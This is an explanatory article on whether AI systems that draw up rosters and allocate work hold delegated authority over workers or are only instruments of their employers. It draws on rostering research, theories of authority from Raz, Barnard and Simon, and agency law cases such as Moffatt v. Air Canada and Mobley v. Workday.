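# Delegating Scheduling and Work-Allocation Authority to AI Systems

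## What is handed over when an AI system allocates work

An allocation system is an AI system that decides or proposes who does which work, when, and with what resources. Hospitals, shops, warehouses and delivery platforms use such systems to draw up rosters and hand out tasks. The tasks go to people or to machine agents, meaning robots or software agents that can take and carry out assignments.

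Using AI to allocate work is a form of algorithmic management, a term that Min Kyung Lee, Daniel Kusbit, Evan Metsky and Laura Dabbish coined in 2015 in a study of the ride-hailing companies Uber and Lyft. They meant software that takes on managerial functions, together with the institutional devices that support it. Manufacturers had directed labour digitally since the 1970s, and later writers applied the term well beyond platforms. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) has surveyed more than 6,000 mid-level managers in six countries. The OECD's *How widespread is algorithmic management in workplaces?* defines the practice as using technological tools to fully or partly automate tasks that human managers traditionally did. The first two of the fifteen uses it lists are allocating work schedules and allocating work activities. Both belong to the category of tools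 that instruct workers, which were in use at about 90% of firms in the United States, 69% across France, Germany, Italy and Spain, and 25% in Japan. These figures overstate the reach of AI because they include tools that don't use it.

### From forecast to roster

The literature review *Personnel scheduling* sets out a 2004 classification by Ernst and colleagues that divides rostering into modules: modelling demand, setting days off, setting shifts, combining shifts into a "line of work", assigning tasks and assigning staff. Not every workplace needs all of them. Where demand varies, a poor forecast can leave too few people working at a busy hour, which reduces output, as *Staff Scheduling for Demand-Responsive Services* (2024) points out. It can also leave too many working at a quiet hour, when some could have been doing something else.

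Then come the constraints. A forklift needs a qualified driver, the law limits hours, a contract guarantees days off, and some people can work only mornings. A constraint is hard if no roster may break it, and soft if a roster may break it at a price. The system searches the rosters that satisfy every hard constraint for the one with the lowest total price,

F = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + … + wₙpₙ

where each p measures how far the roster departs from something desirable and each w is the weight that the designers gave to that departure. Sometimes the price is simply money. In *Robust personnel rostering* (2024) the objective adds up wages, overtime and the pay of outside staff who fill gaps, so an unwelcome shift that breaks no constraint costs no more than a welcome one.

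*Development and operational deployment of a staff rostering system using mathematical optimisation* (Kobayashi, Matsumura and Moriguchi, 2026) describes a system that a water utility in Suita, Japan, has used since May 2026 to roster 14 staff. The system does not forecast demand. Its hard rules require at least six people on ordinary weekdays and exactly six at weekends and on holidays, two of them at a branch office, with at least one section chief present. Nobody may work more than six days in any seven. Breaking a soft rule adds penalty points. A day with one manager present when the target is two adds 1 point, while each Saturday of difference within a month between the employee with the most Saturdays off and the employee with the fewest adds 120,000. Over the 245 days of the team's test, missing second managers could add at most 245 points, so the manager target gives way wherever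 the two aims conflict. The developers settled that ranking by trying out sets of weights and keeping the one whose rosters the operational staff judged acceptable. The program also reads a file of requested days off, but neither the constraints nor the objective uses it.

The same team tested what happens when the hard rules conflict. They moved a monthly meeting from Thursdays to Mondays, which made it impossible for any roster to satisfy every rule. In such cases, a second stage of the program keeps the headcount rules but allows missed weekly days off, with a penalty of a billion points for each. In the test, five employees each got one day off too few in a single September week. Staff use the resulting roster as a reference for revising the inputs, but the designers had decided beforehand that the program would sacrifice days off to maintain headcount.

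The same roster can be a suggestion, a default or an instruction, depending on arrangements outside the software. At Suita it is a suggestion. Staff review and adjust the draft, which takes about an hour of the two to three that a monthly roster now needs (down from 12 to 18, by the estimate of the employee who prepares it). Workforce.com, a vendor of scheduling software, states that its *Scheduling Agent* creates no shifts until a manager approves the plan and never publishes one by itself. A default takes effect unless someone intervenes. Workday's *Workforce Management Agent* comes close to this, since the vendor says it arranges shift swaps and alerts managers for final approval "only when needed". An allocation is an instruction when, for example, a ride-hailing platform sends a driver a job that no manager has looked at. A person who changes or refuses an allocation overrides it, and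 the effort this takes differs greatly between a draft on a manager's desk and a job already on a driver's phone.

### Agents that deal with staff

A roster optimiser takes in files and returns a table. A system built on a language model can also take on parts of a supervisor's job that require conversation, such as asking workers what they would accept, negotiating swaps and, if its deployer permits, granting leave. *StaffPro* (Maritan, 2025) describes such a system. Supervisors state their objectives in ordinary language. The agent proposes schedules to the workers, asks them questions, and estimates their skills and preferences from their replies, on scales that run from "strong aversion" to "strong preference". As formally defined, the problem requires a solution that all the workers involved approve. But if someone asks to be let off a task, a supervisor handles the request by adding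 an exclusion and ordering a new schedule. Maritan tested the agent only on a simulated consulting firm, so it remains unclear how real employees would respond to a scheduler that uses their complaints to build profiles of them.

Instructions in plain language also shift judgement from the person giving them to the agent. *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026) observes that vague instructions give an agent more discretion over how it carries out a task. At Suita, somebody had to decide how much an uneven spread of Saturdays matters, and gave it a weight of 120,000. If a manager instead tells an agent to "be fair about weekends", the agent has to work out what fairness requires in each roster. Some experimenters have gone further and put agents in charge of whole shops and their employees.

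### A third Saturday night

In a hypothetical warehouse, a single AI system assigns work to 40 people and 10 robots. Its latest roster gives one worker a third Saturday night shift in a row and sends the lighter work to the robots.

A system can produce such a roster without malfunctioning. Its objective may contain no term for repeated Saturdays, or it may schedule each period with no record of the last one. Kobayashi and colleagues tried something similar, solving each month without history, and got 16 cases in which an employee had too many days off in a week that straddled two months, because neither month's model counted the whole week. The model in *Robust personnel rostering* uses the previous period's assignments to prevent such errors. The robots may get the light items because their grippers cannot handle anything heavier. The worker cannot tell from the roster alone whether someone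 weighed her weekends against other aims and ranked them lower, or whether her weekends were never part of the calculation.

### Five things under one word

When the firm installed the system, it delegated, meaning that it handed a task, or the power to decide a matter, to another that acts on its behalf. The firm is the principal and the system is the delegate. It is harder to say what the firm handed over, because current definitions combine several things. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), a framework from Google DeepMind, defines delegation as a sequence of decisions about allocating tasks that also transfers authority, responsibility and accountability. This definition may suit engineers who are designing a protocol, but it makes it hard to describe a firm that handed over one of these things and kept the others, as most firms with an allocation system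 probably did.

The task is producing the roster, and a manager can hand it over on its own. For example, a manager who has a spreadsheet fill in a fixed rotation delegates clerical work but no decisions.

Discretion is room to choose among permitted options. The Suita optimiser may have none, since its weights already determine which rosters score best. An agent instructed to be fair clearly has some. A mandate bounds this discretion by stating the scope, limits and duration of what a delegate may decide. The warehouse's mandate might cover shifts and tasks for the coming fortnight, within legal hours, and exclude pay and dismissal. *Legitimate Delegation and the Preservation of Human Agency in Trustworthy Agentic AI* (Mateescu, 2026) treats bounded scope as a condition of legitimate delegation, along with the principal's continuing ability to suspend, modify or revoke what it has granted.

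Authority is the standing to give directives that others have a duty to follow, which differs from the power to get them followed. A system that locks a worker's scanner until she accepts the next job has power over her, whether or not she has a duty to obey it. Much of the technical literature uses "authority" in a weaker sense. *Agentic AI Autonomy Assessment* (Trumpler, Furlan de Assis and colleagues, 2026) defines authority as which decisions an agent may make, and autonomy as how independently it makes them in practice. It ranks allocating tasks among several decision-makers at the top of its scale, as the delegated authority with the most influence over the behaviour of the whole system. But the firm grants this kind of permission to the agent, and the worker is not a party to it, which leaves open whether she has a duty to do as the agent directs.

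Discretion can therefore travel while authority stays behind. *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026) describes a principal that transfers a bounded capacity to perceive, decide and act, and retains the authority that the mandate records. The reverse happens as well: a duty manager may have the standing to order people onto a shift from a roster in which she had no say. (Economists draw a related line between formal authority, the recognised right to decide, and real authority, effective control over the decision.)

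Whoever has to carry out the work is responsible for doing it. A worker becomes responsible for a Saturday night shift as soon as the assignment binds her, though she had no say in the roster. Likewise, someone in the office may remain responsible for entering leave dates correctly long after the software has taken over the rostering decisions.

That leaves accountability, the duty to explain a decision, accept sanctions for it and put it right. *Towards Accountability in the Use of Artificial Intelligence for Public Administrations* (Loi and Spielkamp, 2021) divides accountability into responsibility, answerability and exposure to sanctions. In this account, answerability requires someone able and willing to give reasons and someone else entitled to ask for them. The definition used here adds the duty to put the decision right, because a worker who has lost three Saturdays will want a remedy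 as well as an explanation and someone to hold responsible.

Accountability can also be transferred alone, sometimes perversely. A new shift manager inherits the duty to answer for a roster that predates her. A firm can appoint a "roster owner" who must field every complaint but cannot change the roster. Loi and Spielkamp imagine a personnel officer who, short of time and training, relies on software to rate job applicants. She can report her reasons truthfully, but she does not know that the software is unfit for the post, so her explanation should satisfy nobody. Loi and Spielkamp still hold her responsible for delegating, although management shares responsibility for the conditions in which she did it. In the OECD survey, unclear accountability for wrong decisions was the most common concern among managers who use algorithmic management tools, reported by 28%.

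### Robots, people and the duty to turn up

When an AI system allocates a firm's work, it matters a good deal who or what receives it. A robot with a pallet to move either moves it or fails. If a software agent returns a refusal, the system can treat the refusal as another failure and assign the job elsewhere, and under present practice nobody owes the agent an explanation. A person who receives the same instruction may have a contractual duty to comply, but she may also have a reason to refuse, such as a sick child or two weeks of broken sleep. If she complies, she may still have a grievance that somebody ought to hear.

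Tomašev and colleagues borrow the idea of a zone of indifference from organisation theory. It is the range of instructions that someone who accepts an authority will carry out without deliberating. In current AI systems, they write, safety training and system instructions mark the edge of the zone. For a person, the edge also depends on what has happened before. A worker may accept one Saturday night shift without question but balk at the third in a row, though the instruction is worded the same each time. Her complaint about lighter work going to robots also depends on more than the instruction. If the work had gone to a colleague, she could say that the firm had favoured him at her expense. Robots gain nothing from light loads, so if the arrangement benefits anyone, it is the firm.

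When an AI system assigns a worker her third Saturday night shift in a row, people disagree about whether the system's assignment itself obliges her to turn up, and about who must answer her if she objects. Some hold that a firm can delegate authority to the system, so that an assignment within its mandate binds her just as a supervisor's would. Others regard the system as only an instrument, and say that the firm assigned the shift using software. On an intermediate view, the system is a delegate that exercises real discretion but has no authority over the worker, who owes her duty to comply to the firm alone. Some also hold that a person must make certain allocation decisions whatever the system's standing, and assigning a third Saturday night in a row might well be one of them.

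## The case that an AI system can hold delegated authority

A shift supervisor's instructions bind the people on her shift because the firm gave her a post with a mandate, even if she doesn't own the warehouse and didn't hire anyone in it. While she holds that post, a worker who ignores her roster fails in a duty. People who believe that an AI system can hold delegated authority think it could fill such a post. The best arguments for this view come from theories of authority that philosophers and management writers developed with human superiors in mind, and that require surprisingly little of whoever gives the orders.

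### Authority as a service

The legal philosopher Joseph Raz asked what could justify a person in subjecting her will to someone else's. He called his answer the service conception of authority, and defended a revised version of it in *The Problem of Authority* (2006). Kirby (2017) explains in *The Service Conception* that Raz means practical authority, which gives people reasons to act, whereas an expert gives them reasons to believe. A legitimate command creates a duty by itself, whatever the penalty for ignoring it. Raz thinks this duty combines a reason to do as directed with an "exclusionary" reason not to act on certain opposing considerations.

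Raz's dependence thesis is that an authority should base its directives on reasons that apply to people whether or not anyone gives them an order. A warehouse worker, for example, has several reasons that bear on when she works. She needs the wages, she agreed to work nights, her colleagues want weekends off too, and she sleeps badly after a run of late shifts. A roster that takes account of her sleep and her colleagues' weekends partly meets this requirement.

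Under the normal justification thesis, an authority is legitimate over a worker if she would conform better to her own reasons by following its directives than by trying to work out for herself what those reasons require. She knows more about her sleep than any system does, but the system has records of who is on leave, how many lorries are due and who worked last Saturday, and she probably doesn't.

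If the system passes that test, its directive pre-empts her own weighing of the reasons. Himma, in *Just cause you're smarter than me doesn't give you a right*, quotes Raz's explanation that an authority's decision replaces the reasons on which it depends and is not added to them as another reason. If the roster already allowed for her poor sleep, she would count it twice by weighing it again on Saturday afternoon. She can still think the assignment is a mistake. A child falling ill that morning is arguably different, since a roster published two weeks earlier could not have allowed for it.

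Raz adds an independence condition, under which others can have authority over a matter only if getting it right is more important than deciding it for oneself. The choice of which loading dock a worker uses easily meets this condition. Whether she keeps Saturdays free for worship, or to play in a band, is a harder case, because people shape their lives through such commitments, and Raz regards shaping one's own life as part of what makes a life good.

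None of these conditions expressly requires the authority to be human. Kirby points out that, for Raz, whether the normal justification and independence conditions hold is generally a matter of fact, regardless of what either party believes. A system without beliefs could therefore satisfy both. The dependence condition is harder for a system to meet, since Kirby takes it to require that directives come from the authority's own attempt to assess and weigh the subject's reasons. It would be a stretch to say that the optimiser at Suita, with its fixed weights, attempts to weigh anyone's reasons. A language-model agent that asks workers what they would accept and revises the schedule comes closer. A defender can reply that the worker benefits from a directive that reflects her reasons, however it came to reflect them. But if the developers did the weighing, they arguably hold the authority as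 well.

### When several rosters would do

The service conception fits an allocation system best where people need to coordinate. Suppose that six of the warehouse's 40 people must work on Saturday night. There are 3,838,380 ways to choose six people from 40, and many acceptable choices may remain even after leave, qualifications and legal rest periods rule out most of them. No worker can tell from her own reasons whether she should be one of the six. If they all decide for themselves, two people might turn up, or fifteen. Once the system publishes a list and the others plan their weekends around it, each person named has a new reason to come in.

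The Canadian legal scholar Hugo Cyr has applied Raz's theses to automated decision tools. His presentation for lawyers, *Artificial Intelligence, Government Decisions and Legitimate Authority*, uses coordination as an example of how an authority's directives can help people act for the right reasons. Cyr also says that following a directive saves the time and energy of full deliberation. Both benefits seem to apply in a warehouse, where 40 people cannot meet every time somebody calls in sick.

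A work schedule has to be adjusted as circumstances change, and an AI system that does this well helps workers do what they have reason to do in a way that a lottery does not. A lottery held on Monday could also produce a list, but it cannot find a replacement at five o'clock on Saturday or adjust the list when both of the people with forklift licences have just swapped out. The fact that nobody has a duty to obey a lottery therefore does not settle whether workers can have a duty to follow an AI system's schedule.

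The need for coordination does less to explain why the worker should be on the list for a third week. If 100 rosters would staff the dock equally well, and 90 of them would give her the night off, the need for a single roster does not justify choosing one of the other ten. She may still have a duty to work the shift. The normal justification thesis compares following the system with not following it, and a system that is sometimes unfair may still do better than 40 people guessing. If so, she ought to turn up, but she also has a legitimate complaint about the assignment.

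### A roster built for profit

The argument so far assumes that the roster reflects the workers' reasons. Cyr asks what an automated system has been trained to optimise, and many allocation systems optimise the employer's costs. Where the objective includes only money, as in *Robust personnel rostering*, the roster would reflect a worker's reasons better than her own judgement only by coincidence.

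A defender has several replies. One is that taking the job gave her new reasons. She promised to work, she depends on the firm staying in business, and she has reason to carry a fair share of the unpopular shifts. A cost-minimising roster may serve those reasons tolerably well. This reply works for much of a normal week, when the interests of firm and worker overlap, but it is weak where they conflict, for instance when the system splits her shift in two to save an hour's pay. It also relies heavily on her promise to the firm, which suggests that her duty is to the firm.

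The more effective reply is that human supervisors serve profit too. If serving profit disqualifies the system, it also disqualifies most managers, yet few people conclude that workers never have a duty to follow a manager's roster. The system's objective can also be changed. *Relational Norms for Human-AI Cooperation* (Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical AI supervisor with the goal of maximising productivity while keeping employees satisfied. A firm could add a penalty to the objective for assigning someone a third consecutive Saturday, which would bring the roster closer to what dependence requires. The objection therefore counts against particular systems, perhaps including the majority now in use, but does not show that no system could qualify.

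The worker may be unable to tell which sort of system she has. Raz wrote in 2006 that an authority's legitimacy must be knowable to its subjects, because people who cannot form trustworthy beliefs about who has authority over them will follow the right directives only by luck. Kirby argues that other parts of Raz's work count against this requirement, but that Raz needs it to preserve his claim that people who follow an authority still rely on their own judgement. Placani (2021) doubts that subjects can feasibly meet the requirement.

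The knowability condition may be less demanding in a warehouse than it sounds. On Kirby's reading, the worker must be able to make whatever inquiry suits the importance of the matter, even if she never makes it. A single shift hardly calls for an audit of the source code, but she must be able to find out whether the scheduling objective gives any weight to repeated Saturday shifts. She can't do so if the firm keeps the weights secret. If knowability is a condition of authority, the system would then not have authority over her, even if the hidden weights were excellent.

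Cyr raises a related difficulty about pre-emption. People who treat something as an authority are not supposed to check the reasons behind each directive, yet procedural fairness may require that somebody can explain an automated decision. The two can be reconciled because pre-emption concerns only what the worker does on Saturday night. She can still demand an explanation on Monday and use what she learns to decide whether the system should be followed next month.

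### Barnard and the consent of the person directed

Even a system that passed all of Raz's tests would face the complaint in Himma's title. Being better than I am at drawing up rosters does not give someone the right to draw up mine. Hershovitz, in *Legitimacy, Democracy, and Razian Authority*, argues that the normal justification thesis fails to capture what makes a democratic authority legitimate. *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (2026) similarly warns that people who treat a well-aligned AI system as legitimate mistake performance for authorisation. Raz did discuss whether consent might provide the missing link between ruler and ruled, but by Kirby's account he thought it could be decisive only in marginal cases.

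In a workplace, consent is a more promising source of authorisation, since workers have agreed to take direction from somebody. Chester Barnard, president of the New Jersey Bell telephone company, based his theory of authority on individual consent in *The Functions of the Executive* (1938). According to Isomura's *The Theory of Authority and Communication* (2021), Barnard defined authority as the character of a communication that members of an organisation accept. On this view, a superior who issues an order that nobody accepts has failed to exercise authority.

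Barnard held that a person accepts a communication as authoritative only when four conditions hold together: she understands it; she believes, when she decides, that it is consistent with the organisation's purpose; she believes it is compatible with her personal interest as a whole; and she is mentally and physically able to comply.

A message on the worker's phone that reads "Saturday, 22:00 to 06:00, dock 4" can meet the first condition as easily as a supervisor's note. It will normally meet the second, because warehouses need people at docks. A third consecutive Saturday makes the third condition harder to meet, though a worker who values the job may still judge that the assignment is in her interest overall. The fourth fails if two weeks of broken sleep have left her unfit to drive a forklift, and a system with no record of those weeks is prone to issue such an order. None of the conditions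 concerns the sender, so an automated assignment can meet all four, and an order does not meet them just because a human supervisor gave it.

Barnard also observed that people attribute authority to communications from superior positions, to a considerable extent regardless of the ability of whoever holds the position. He called this authority of position and distinguished it from the authority of leadership, which able people earn. If authority attaches to the scheduler's position, and a firm puts an AI system in that position and tells everyone so, workers may well keep treating the scheduler's instructions as binding.

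But the worker may be accepting her employer's authority rather than the system's. Her contract is with the firm, and her duty to follow the system would end if the firm said nobody had to. A defender of the system's authority can reply that the same is true of a human supervisor, whose orders lose their force once the firm removes her. All delegated authority ends when whoever granted it withdraws it, so the system's dependence on the firm does not show that it has no authority. Still, the supervisor and the system may both merely pass on obligations that workers owe to the firm, and Barnard's conditions give no way to tell whether they do only this or hold authority themselves.

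Others have found the theory too weak to support lasting organisations. *Authority Revisited* (1967), a trade journal article, accepts that acceptance explains who leads an informal group, but finds it incomprehensible that a formal organisation could depend on subordinates accepting or rejecting each manager. Barnard's zone of indifference partly answers this objection. Workers do not decide afresh whether to accept each order, and the zone widens the more the job's benefits outweigh its burdens. The same roster could therefore carry authority over a well-paid worker and very little over one about to leave.

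### What workers agree to in Simon's model

In *A Formal Theory of the Employment Relationship* (1951), the economist and political scientist Herbert Simon modeled acceptance formally. He distinguished an employment contract from a sales contract, and asked when rational parties would prefer employment and what limits they would place on the employer's authority. If the worker does x for a wage w, the employer's satisfaction is F₁(x) − a₁w and the worker's is F₂(x) + a₂w. F₁ and F₂ measure how much each party gains or loses from the work itself, and a₁ and a₂ measure how much each values money. In a sales contract, the parties fix both x and w at the start. In an employment contract, they fix w and a set of acceptable tasks, and the employer picks x from the set later, when more is known.

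An invented example shows why both sides might want the firm to choose the worker's shift after the contract is agreed. Either Friday or Saturday will be busy, with equal probability, and the firm will learn which on Thursday. The worker's presence is worth £200 to the firm on the busy night and £40 on the quiet one. Working costs her the equivalent of £20 on a Friday and £30 on a Saturday. A contract for Fridays alone is worth £120 to the firm on average and costs her £20, so they have a joint gain of £100 to divide through the wage. If the firm chooses on Thursday, it gets £200 every week, her average cost is £25, and the joint gain rises to £175. If working a Saturday cost her more than £180, the joint gain would be smaller than under the Friday contract, and sensible parties would exclude Saturdays from the firm's choices.

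In *Formal and Real Authority*, the economists Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole quote Simon's definition, under which a worker accepts authority when the boss's decision determines her behaviour. She will generally do so only if the boss's choice stays within her "area of acceptance". How the boss chooses makes no difference in the model. An employer could use intuition, ask a deputy, or run a program, and the worker's side of the bargain would be the same. Simon (1991) observed that most people active in a modern economy are employees, so many people have already agreed to an arrangement into which an allocation system would fit.

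Under the model, a firm also cannot give a system more authority than workers gave the firm, so a valid mandate has to lie within the area of acceptance. If working three Saturdays in a row falls outside that area, neither the system nor a manager can oblige the worker to do it.

A less obvious difficulty arises when the set of orders a worker has agreed to accept stays the same but a different decision-maker chooses from it. In the example, the worker's average cost was £25 because the firm called her in on Saturday half the time. Suppose a new system finds that using her every Saturday saves a few pence. Her cost rises to £30, although she agreed to accept every assignment. Workers may agree to a wide range of orders because they expect a human manager to avoid the worst of them. Uno (2020), in *雇用契約は売買契約とどう違うのか* ("How does an employment contract differ from a sales contract?"), notes that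 the parties exchange nothing when they sign, that the work then proceeds under orders, and that employment therefore involves many implicit contracts. The expectation that a manager will show restraint is plausibly one of them.

A defender could concede the point and require the firm to get workers' agreement again. The firm would tell workers how the system chooses, let them or their union negotiate its mandate, and adjust the wage if the pattern of shifts gets worse. Workers would then have agreed to allocation by the system as well as employment by the firm, which also weakens the complaint that they had accepted only their employer.

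### Legal agents that are not persons

An AI system may not need to be a person to hold an office. In *A Legal Theory for Autonomous Artificial Agents* (2011), Samir Chopra and Laurence White proposed that the law treat some artificial agents as legal agents without making them persons. In the law of agency, an agent acts for a principal and can change the principal's legal position towards others, within the authority the principal has granted. The agent does not need full legal capacity. Roman slaves made contracts that bound their masters although they had no legal personality, and the common law has long allowed minors to act as agents in contracts they could not have made for themselves. Chopra and White saw no reason in principle why a program that negotiates and concludes contracts should not also be treated as an agent, with liability staying with its operator.

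They preferred this to treating the program as a tool, partly because agency law has rules for when an agent exceeds its authority. If the warehouse's system sends the worker a notice cutting her hourly rate, but its mandate excludes pay, it has no actual authority to make the cut and her rate stays the same. Suppose instead that the system offers her double pay for Saturdays, which an internal rule forbids, through the app the firm has always used for shift offers. She may be able to rely on apparent authority, the doctrine that holds a principal to what it led others reasonably to believe about its agent. Giving the system a mandate could therefore protect the workers it directs.

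Chopra and White's proposal has not become general law. The American Law Institute's *Restatement (Third) of Agency* (2006) treats computer programs as instrumentalities of the people who use them. Even if courts adopted the proposal, "authority" in agency law is chiefly a power to change the principal's legal relations, which does not by itself entitle an agent to give orders. The two overlap in employment, where a worker's contract normally obliges her to follow reasonable instructions from her employer or its agents. Under Chopra and White's argument, an AI system's instructions could count among these, though she would still owe her legal duty to the employer.

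Aaron Baird and Likoebe Maruping reached a similar description from research on information systems. In *The Next Generation of Research on IS Use* (2021), they argued that scholars should stop treating all software as a passive tool. They defined delegation as the transfer of rights and responsibilities for a task and its outcome to another party, and held that people and systems can each delegate to the other. Each party brings endowments, preferences and a role. The delegating party appraises the other, distributes rights and responsibilities, and coordinates the work.

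An allocation system fits this pattern in both directions. The firm delegates rostering to the system, which then matches workers' skills to the night's jobs and assigns one of those jobs to a worker, along with responsibility for getting it done. The theory describes such a workplace better than an account in which people simply use software, because the people on the dock are not using the system in any ordinary sense. But Baird and Maruping set out to explain how people and systems divide tasks, not to show that a worker has a moral duty to accept what a system delegates to her.

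### Authority gained by competence

Authority can also develop informally. Earp and colleagues describe a hierarchy function of relationships, in which people with unequal authority coordinate to their mutual benefit. They suggest that if an AI system keeps performing well in some field, people may begin to defer to it, and a hierarchy can form without anyone setting it up. Their example is an AI teacher that explains things well, responds to signs of confusion and sets assignments from which students learn. When it tells the class to hand in their homework, the students and their parents may come to feel that the students are obliged to do so, and not only because a human with higher authority backs the instruction.

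After a year of accurate rosters that share out the bad shifts fairly, the warehouse workers might similarly settle disputes by checking what the system assigned, and think badly of a colleague who ignored it. They would then be treating the system's decision as a reason in itself, which is close to what Raz meant by authority.

Earp and colleagues do not claim that such feelings would be correct, and they leave open whether an AI system could have true authority. If authority requires the capacity for moral responsibility, a system may resemble a child who gives orders to her older siblings, who may play along but have no obligation to obey. In *Automatic Authorities* (2024), the philosopher Seth Lazar similarly demands that those who exercise power within an institution have the authority to do so. A defender of the system can reply that one party sometimes has the standing to give an order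 while another is responsible for it. A firm often answers for a supervisor's roster, and it could agree in advance to answer for every roster the system produces. The firm can explain a decision and put it right, which is enough if responsibility matters for those reasons. It is not enough if only a being that could itself be at fault can place others under a duty.

*The Role of Authority* further objects that being able to play a role is not enough to establish authority, and that the practices in which roles such as teacher or chef take part must also be justified. A defender of AI authority can build on this objection. If the practice of having someone assign shifts is justified, and most workplaces could hardly run without it, then the question is whether it stays justified once a machine fills the role. Cyr's answer would vary with the decision. He separates functional authorities,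 which people value for getting things right, from existential ones, where it matters more that the decision is our own or that a responsible moral agent made it, a distinction he developed in *Functional and Existential Authorities* (2015). In his view, which group a decision belongs to depends on how people regard it. Workers might regard the choice of loading dock as functional but the choice of who works on Christmas Eve as existential.

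Informal authority and Barnard's acceptance are both hard to distinguish from submission. A worker who cannot afford to lose her job will find almost any order compatible with her interest as a whole, so her desperation can satisfy Barnard's third condition. *Incorporating the contrary*, a critique of his book, argues that he was trying to legitimate the dominance of formal organisation in society. According to *Barnard's Regret*, Barnard himself later had doubts and came to believe that moral responsibility might guide people in organisations more powerfully than executive authority. The article proposes replacing self-interested indifference with ethical acceptance. A full roster, or an experiment in which people obey a machine, is therefore poor evidence of legitimacy unless the people involved could have borne the consequences of refusing.

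A firm could find out more about why workers comply if it stopped locking scanners and let everyone turn down one shift a month without giving a reason or losing pay or future work. If people used the option when a child was ill and otherwise turned up because the roster had their names on it, fear would no longer explain their compliance. They might still be turning up for the firm's sake, or for the five colleagues who would otherwise be short-handed.

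## The case that an AI system is only an instrument of those who deploy it

If workers come in on Saturday for the firm's sake, we may not need to suppose that the system directed them. Drivers have a duty to stop at a red light, but nobody thinks the light has authority over them. The duty comes from traffic law, and the light shows them what the law requires at that moment. In many cities, software sets the length of each phase using sensors in the road, so a driver may wait 40 seconds at a junction without any official having decided that she should, but she still has no duty to the software.

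People who regard allocation systems as instruments hold that a roster is the firm's own act, even when software produces it. The worker agreed to work the shifts the firm gives her, and the firm uses software to work out and announce those shifts. In their view, if she is given a third Saturday in a row, the firm gave it to her, and a manager who tells her that "the system decided" has not given her an answer. Much of the case for this view comes from private law, where courts have long had to decide who counts as acting for somebody else.

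### What makes someone an agent

The American Law Institute's *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, quoted in *Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2026), defines agency as a fiduciary relationship. This relationship arises when one person, the principal, shows that it wants another to act for it and under its control, and the other agrees. *Algorithm as Agent* (Chang, 2026) breaks this into four elements: the principal's assent, action on the principal's behalf, the principal's control, and the agent's assent, which the agent can show simply by performing the service.

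The warehouse's system seems to meet most of this definition. The firm installed it, it produces rosters for the firm's purposes, and the firm can change its settings or switch it off. But much the same is true of a forklift, so the case for excluding software depends on the remaining parts of the definition. An agent has agreed to act, and from then on owes the principal loyalty. She may not take secret profits or serve a rival, and she must pass on what the principal would want to know. If she breaks these duties, she may have to pay, but software has no assets to pay with. Its developers could train it never to favour a rival, but *Agents Aren't Agents*, a position paper by Inyoung Cheong and co-authors, points out that programming a system to behave dutifully does not put it under a legal duty.

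The legal concept of actual authority also fits software badly. An agent has actual authority when she reasonably believes, from what the principal has said or done, that the principal wants her to act as she does. If a director tells the duty manager to fill Saturday night "whatever it takes", and she reasonably understands this to cover double pay, she has actual authority to offer it, even if the director had something cheaper in mind. This test depends on the agent's beliefs, but a roster optimiser has no beliefs about the firm's wishes, and whether a language model does is disputed.

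Apparent authority could extend to software more easily, because it depends on the worker's beliefs rather than the software's. It is also less necessary there, because ordinary contract law already lets the worker hold the firm to what its words and conduct reasonably convey. If the firm's app offers her double pay, she can collect it without anyone deciding that the app is an agent.

The Restatement's comment on its definition of a person says that a principal or an agent must be able to hold legal rights and owe legal obligations. A computer program cannot, so it can be neither, and programs are "at present" instrumentalities of the people who use them. The comment adds that this remains true when a program malfunctions, even in a way that neither its designer nor its user anticipated. If faulty software keeps the worker on the dock past the legal limit, the firm's position is the same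 as if a broken clock had kept her there.

### How software can bind a firm

American law on electronic contracts prevents firms from disowning what their software promises on the ground that software is not an agent. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act (1999), a model law that nearly every state has adopted, defines an "electronic agent" as a program or other automated means that someone uses to initiate an action, or respond to one, without an individual reviewing it. Despite the name, the act's official comment describes such a program as a tool of the person who uses it, and says that person is generally responsible for the results because a tool has no volition of its own.

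Under the same act, two electronic agents can form a contract between the people using them even if no individual knew of it. The federal E-SIGN Act (2000) forbids courts to reject a contract solely because an electronic agent helped to form it, provided the agent's action is legally attributable to the person it would bind. E-SIGN leaves other law to determine when an action is attributable. For example, if the warehouse's system offers a shift at double pay at 3 a.m., and the worker's own scheduling assistant accepts while she sleeps, she and the firm may have a contract. The law attributes each program's action to the party that used it, and neither program needs any authority of its own.

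Air Canada's website chatbot told a passenger that he could claim a bereavement discount after travelling, which the airline's policy did not allow. The airline suggested to British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the tribunal rejected this because the chatbot was part of the airline's website, and held the airline liable for negligent misrepresentation. A worker with a grievance has reason to like this result, because the instrument view prevents her employer from referring her to the AI system instead of answering the grievance itself.

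### Mobley v. Workday

The best-known American lawsuit over software involved in employment decisions concerns hiring. Derek Mobley, a Black man over forty who has anxiety and depression, applied for more than 100 jobs at companies that used screening tools from Workday, the vendor whose shift-swapping agent was discussed earlier. All of them rejected him. He sent one application at 12:55 a.m. and received the rejection within an hour. In 2023 he sued Workday, but not the employers.

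American anti-discrimination statutes define "employer" to include "any agent" of an employer. Workday argued that, as a software vendor, it was outside those statutes. Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California let the case proceed on the theory that Workday had acted as the employers' agent (*Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion to Dismiss*, 2024). Taking Mobley's allegations as true, as a judge must at that stage, she found it plausible that employers had delegated to Workday their traditional function of rejecting applicants or advancing them to interview. She rejected his alternative theory that Workday was an employment agency because he had not adequately alleged that it finds workers for employers.

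Parts of the order read as though the software were the agent. Lin described employers as delegating hiring functions to Workday's tools, and found nothing in the statutes that distinguishes delegation to "an automated agent" from delegation to a live human. But the defendant was a company, which can sign contracts and pay damages, and she concluded that the company could be liable as an agent. Chang's essay is similarly ambiguous, because its title calls the algorithm an agent but its argument is about vendors. Chang also cites a California regulation of October 2025 that defines an agent as a person who exercises an employer's traditional functions on its behalf, including through an automated decision system. Under that definition, the software is the means by which the person acts.

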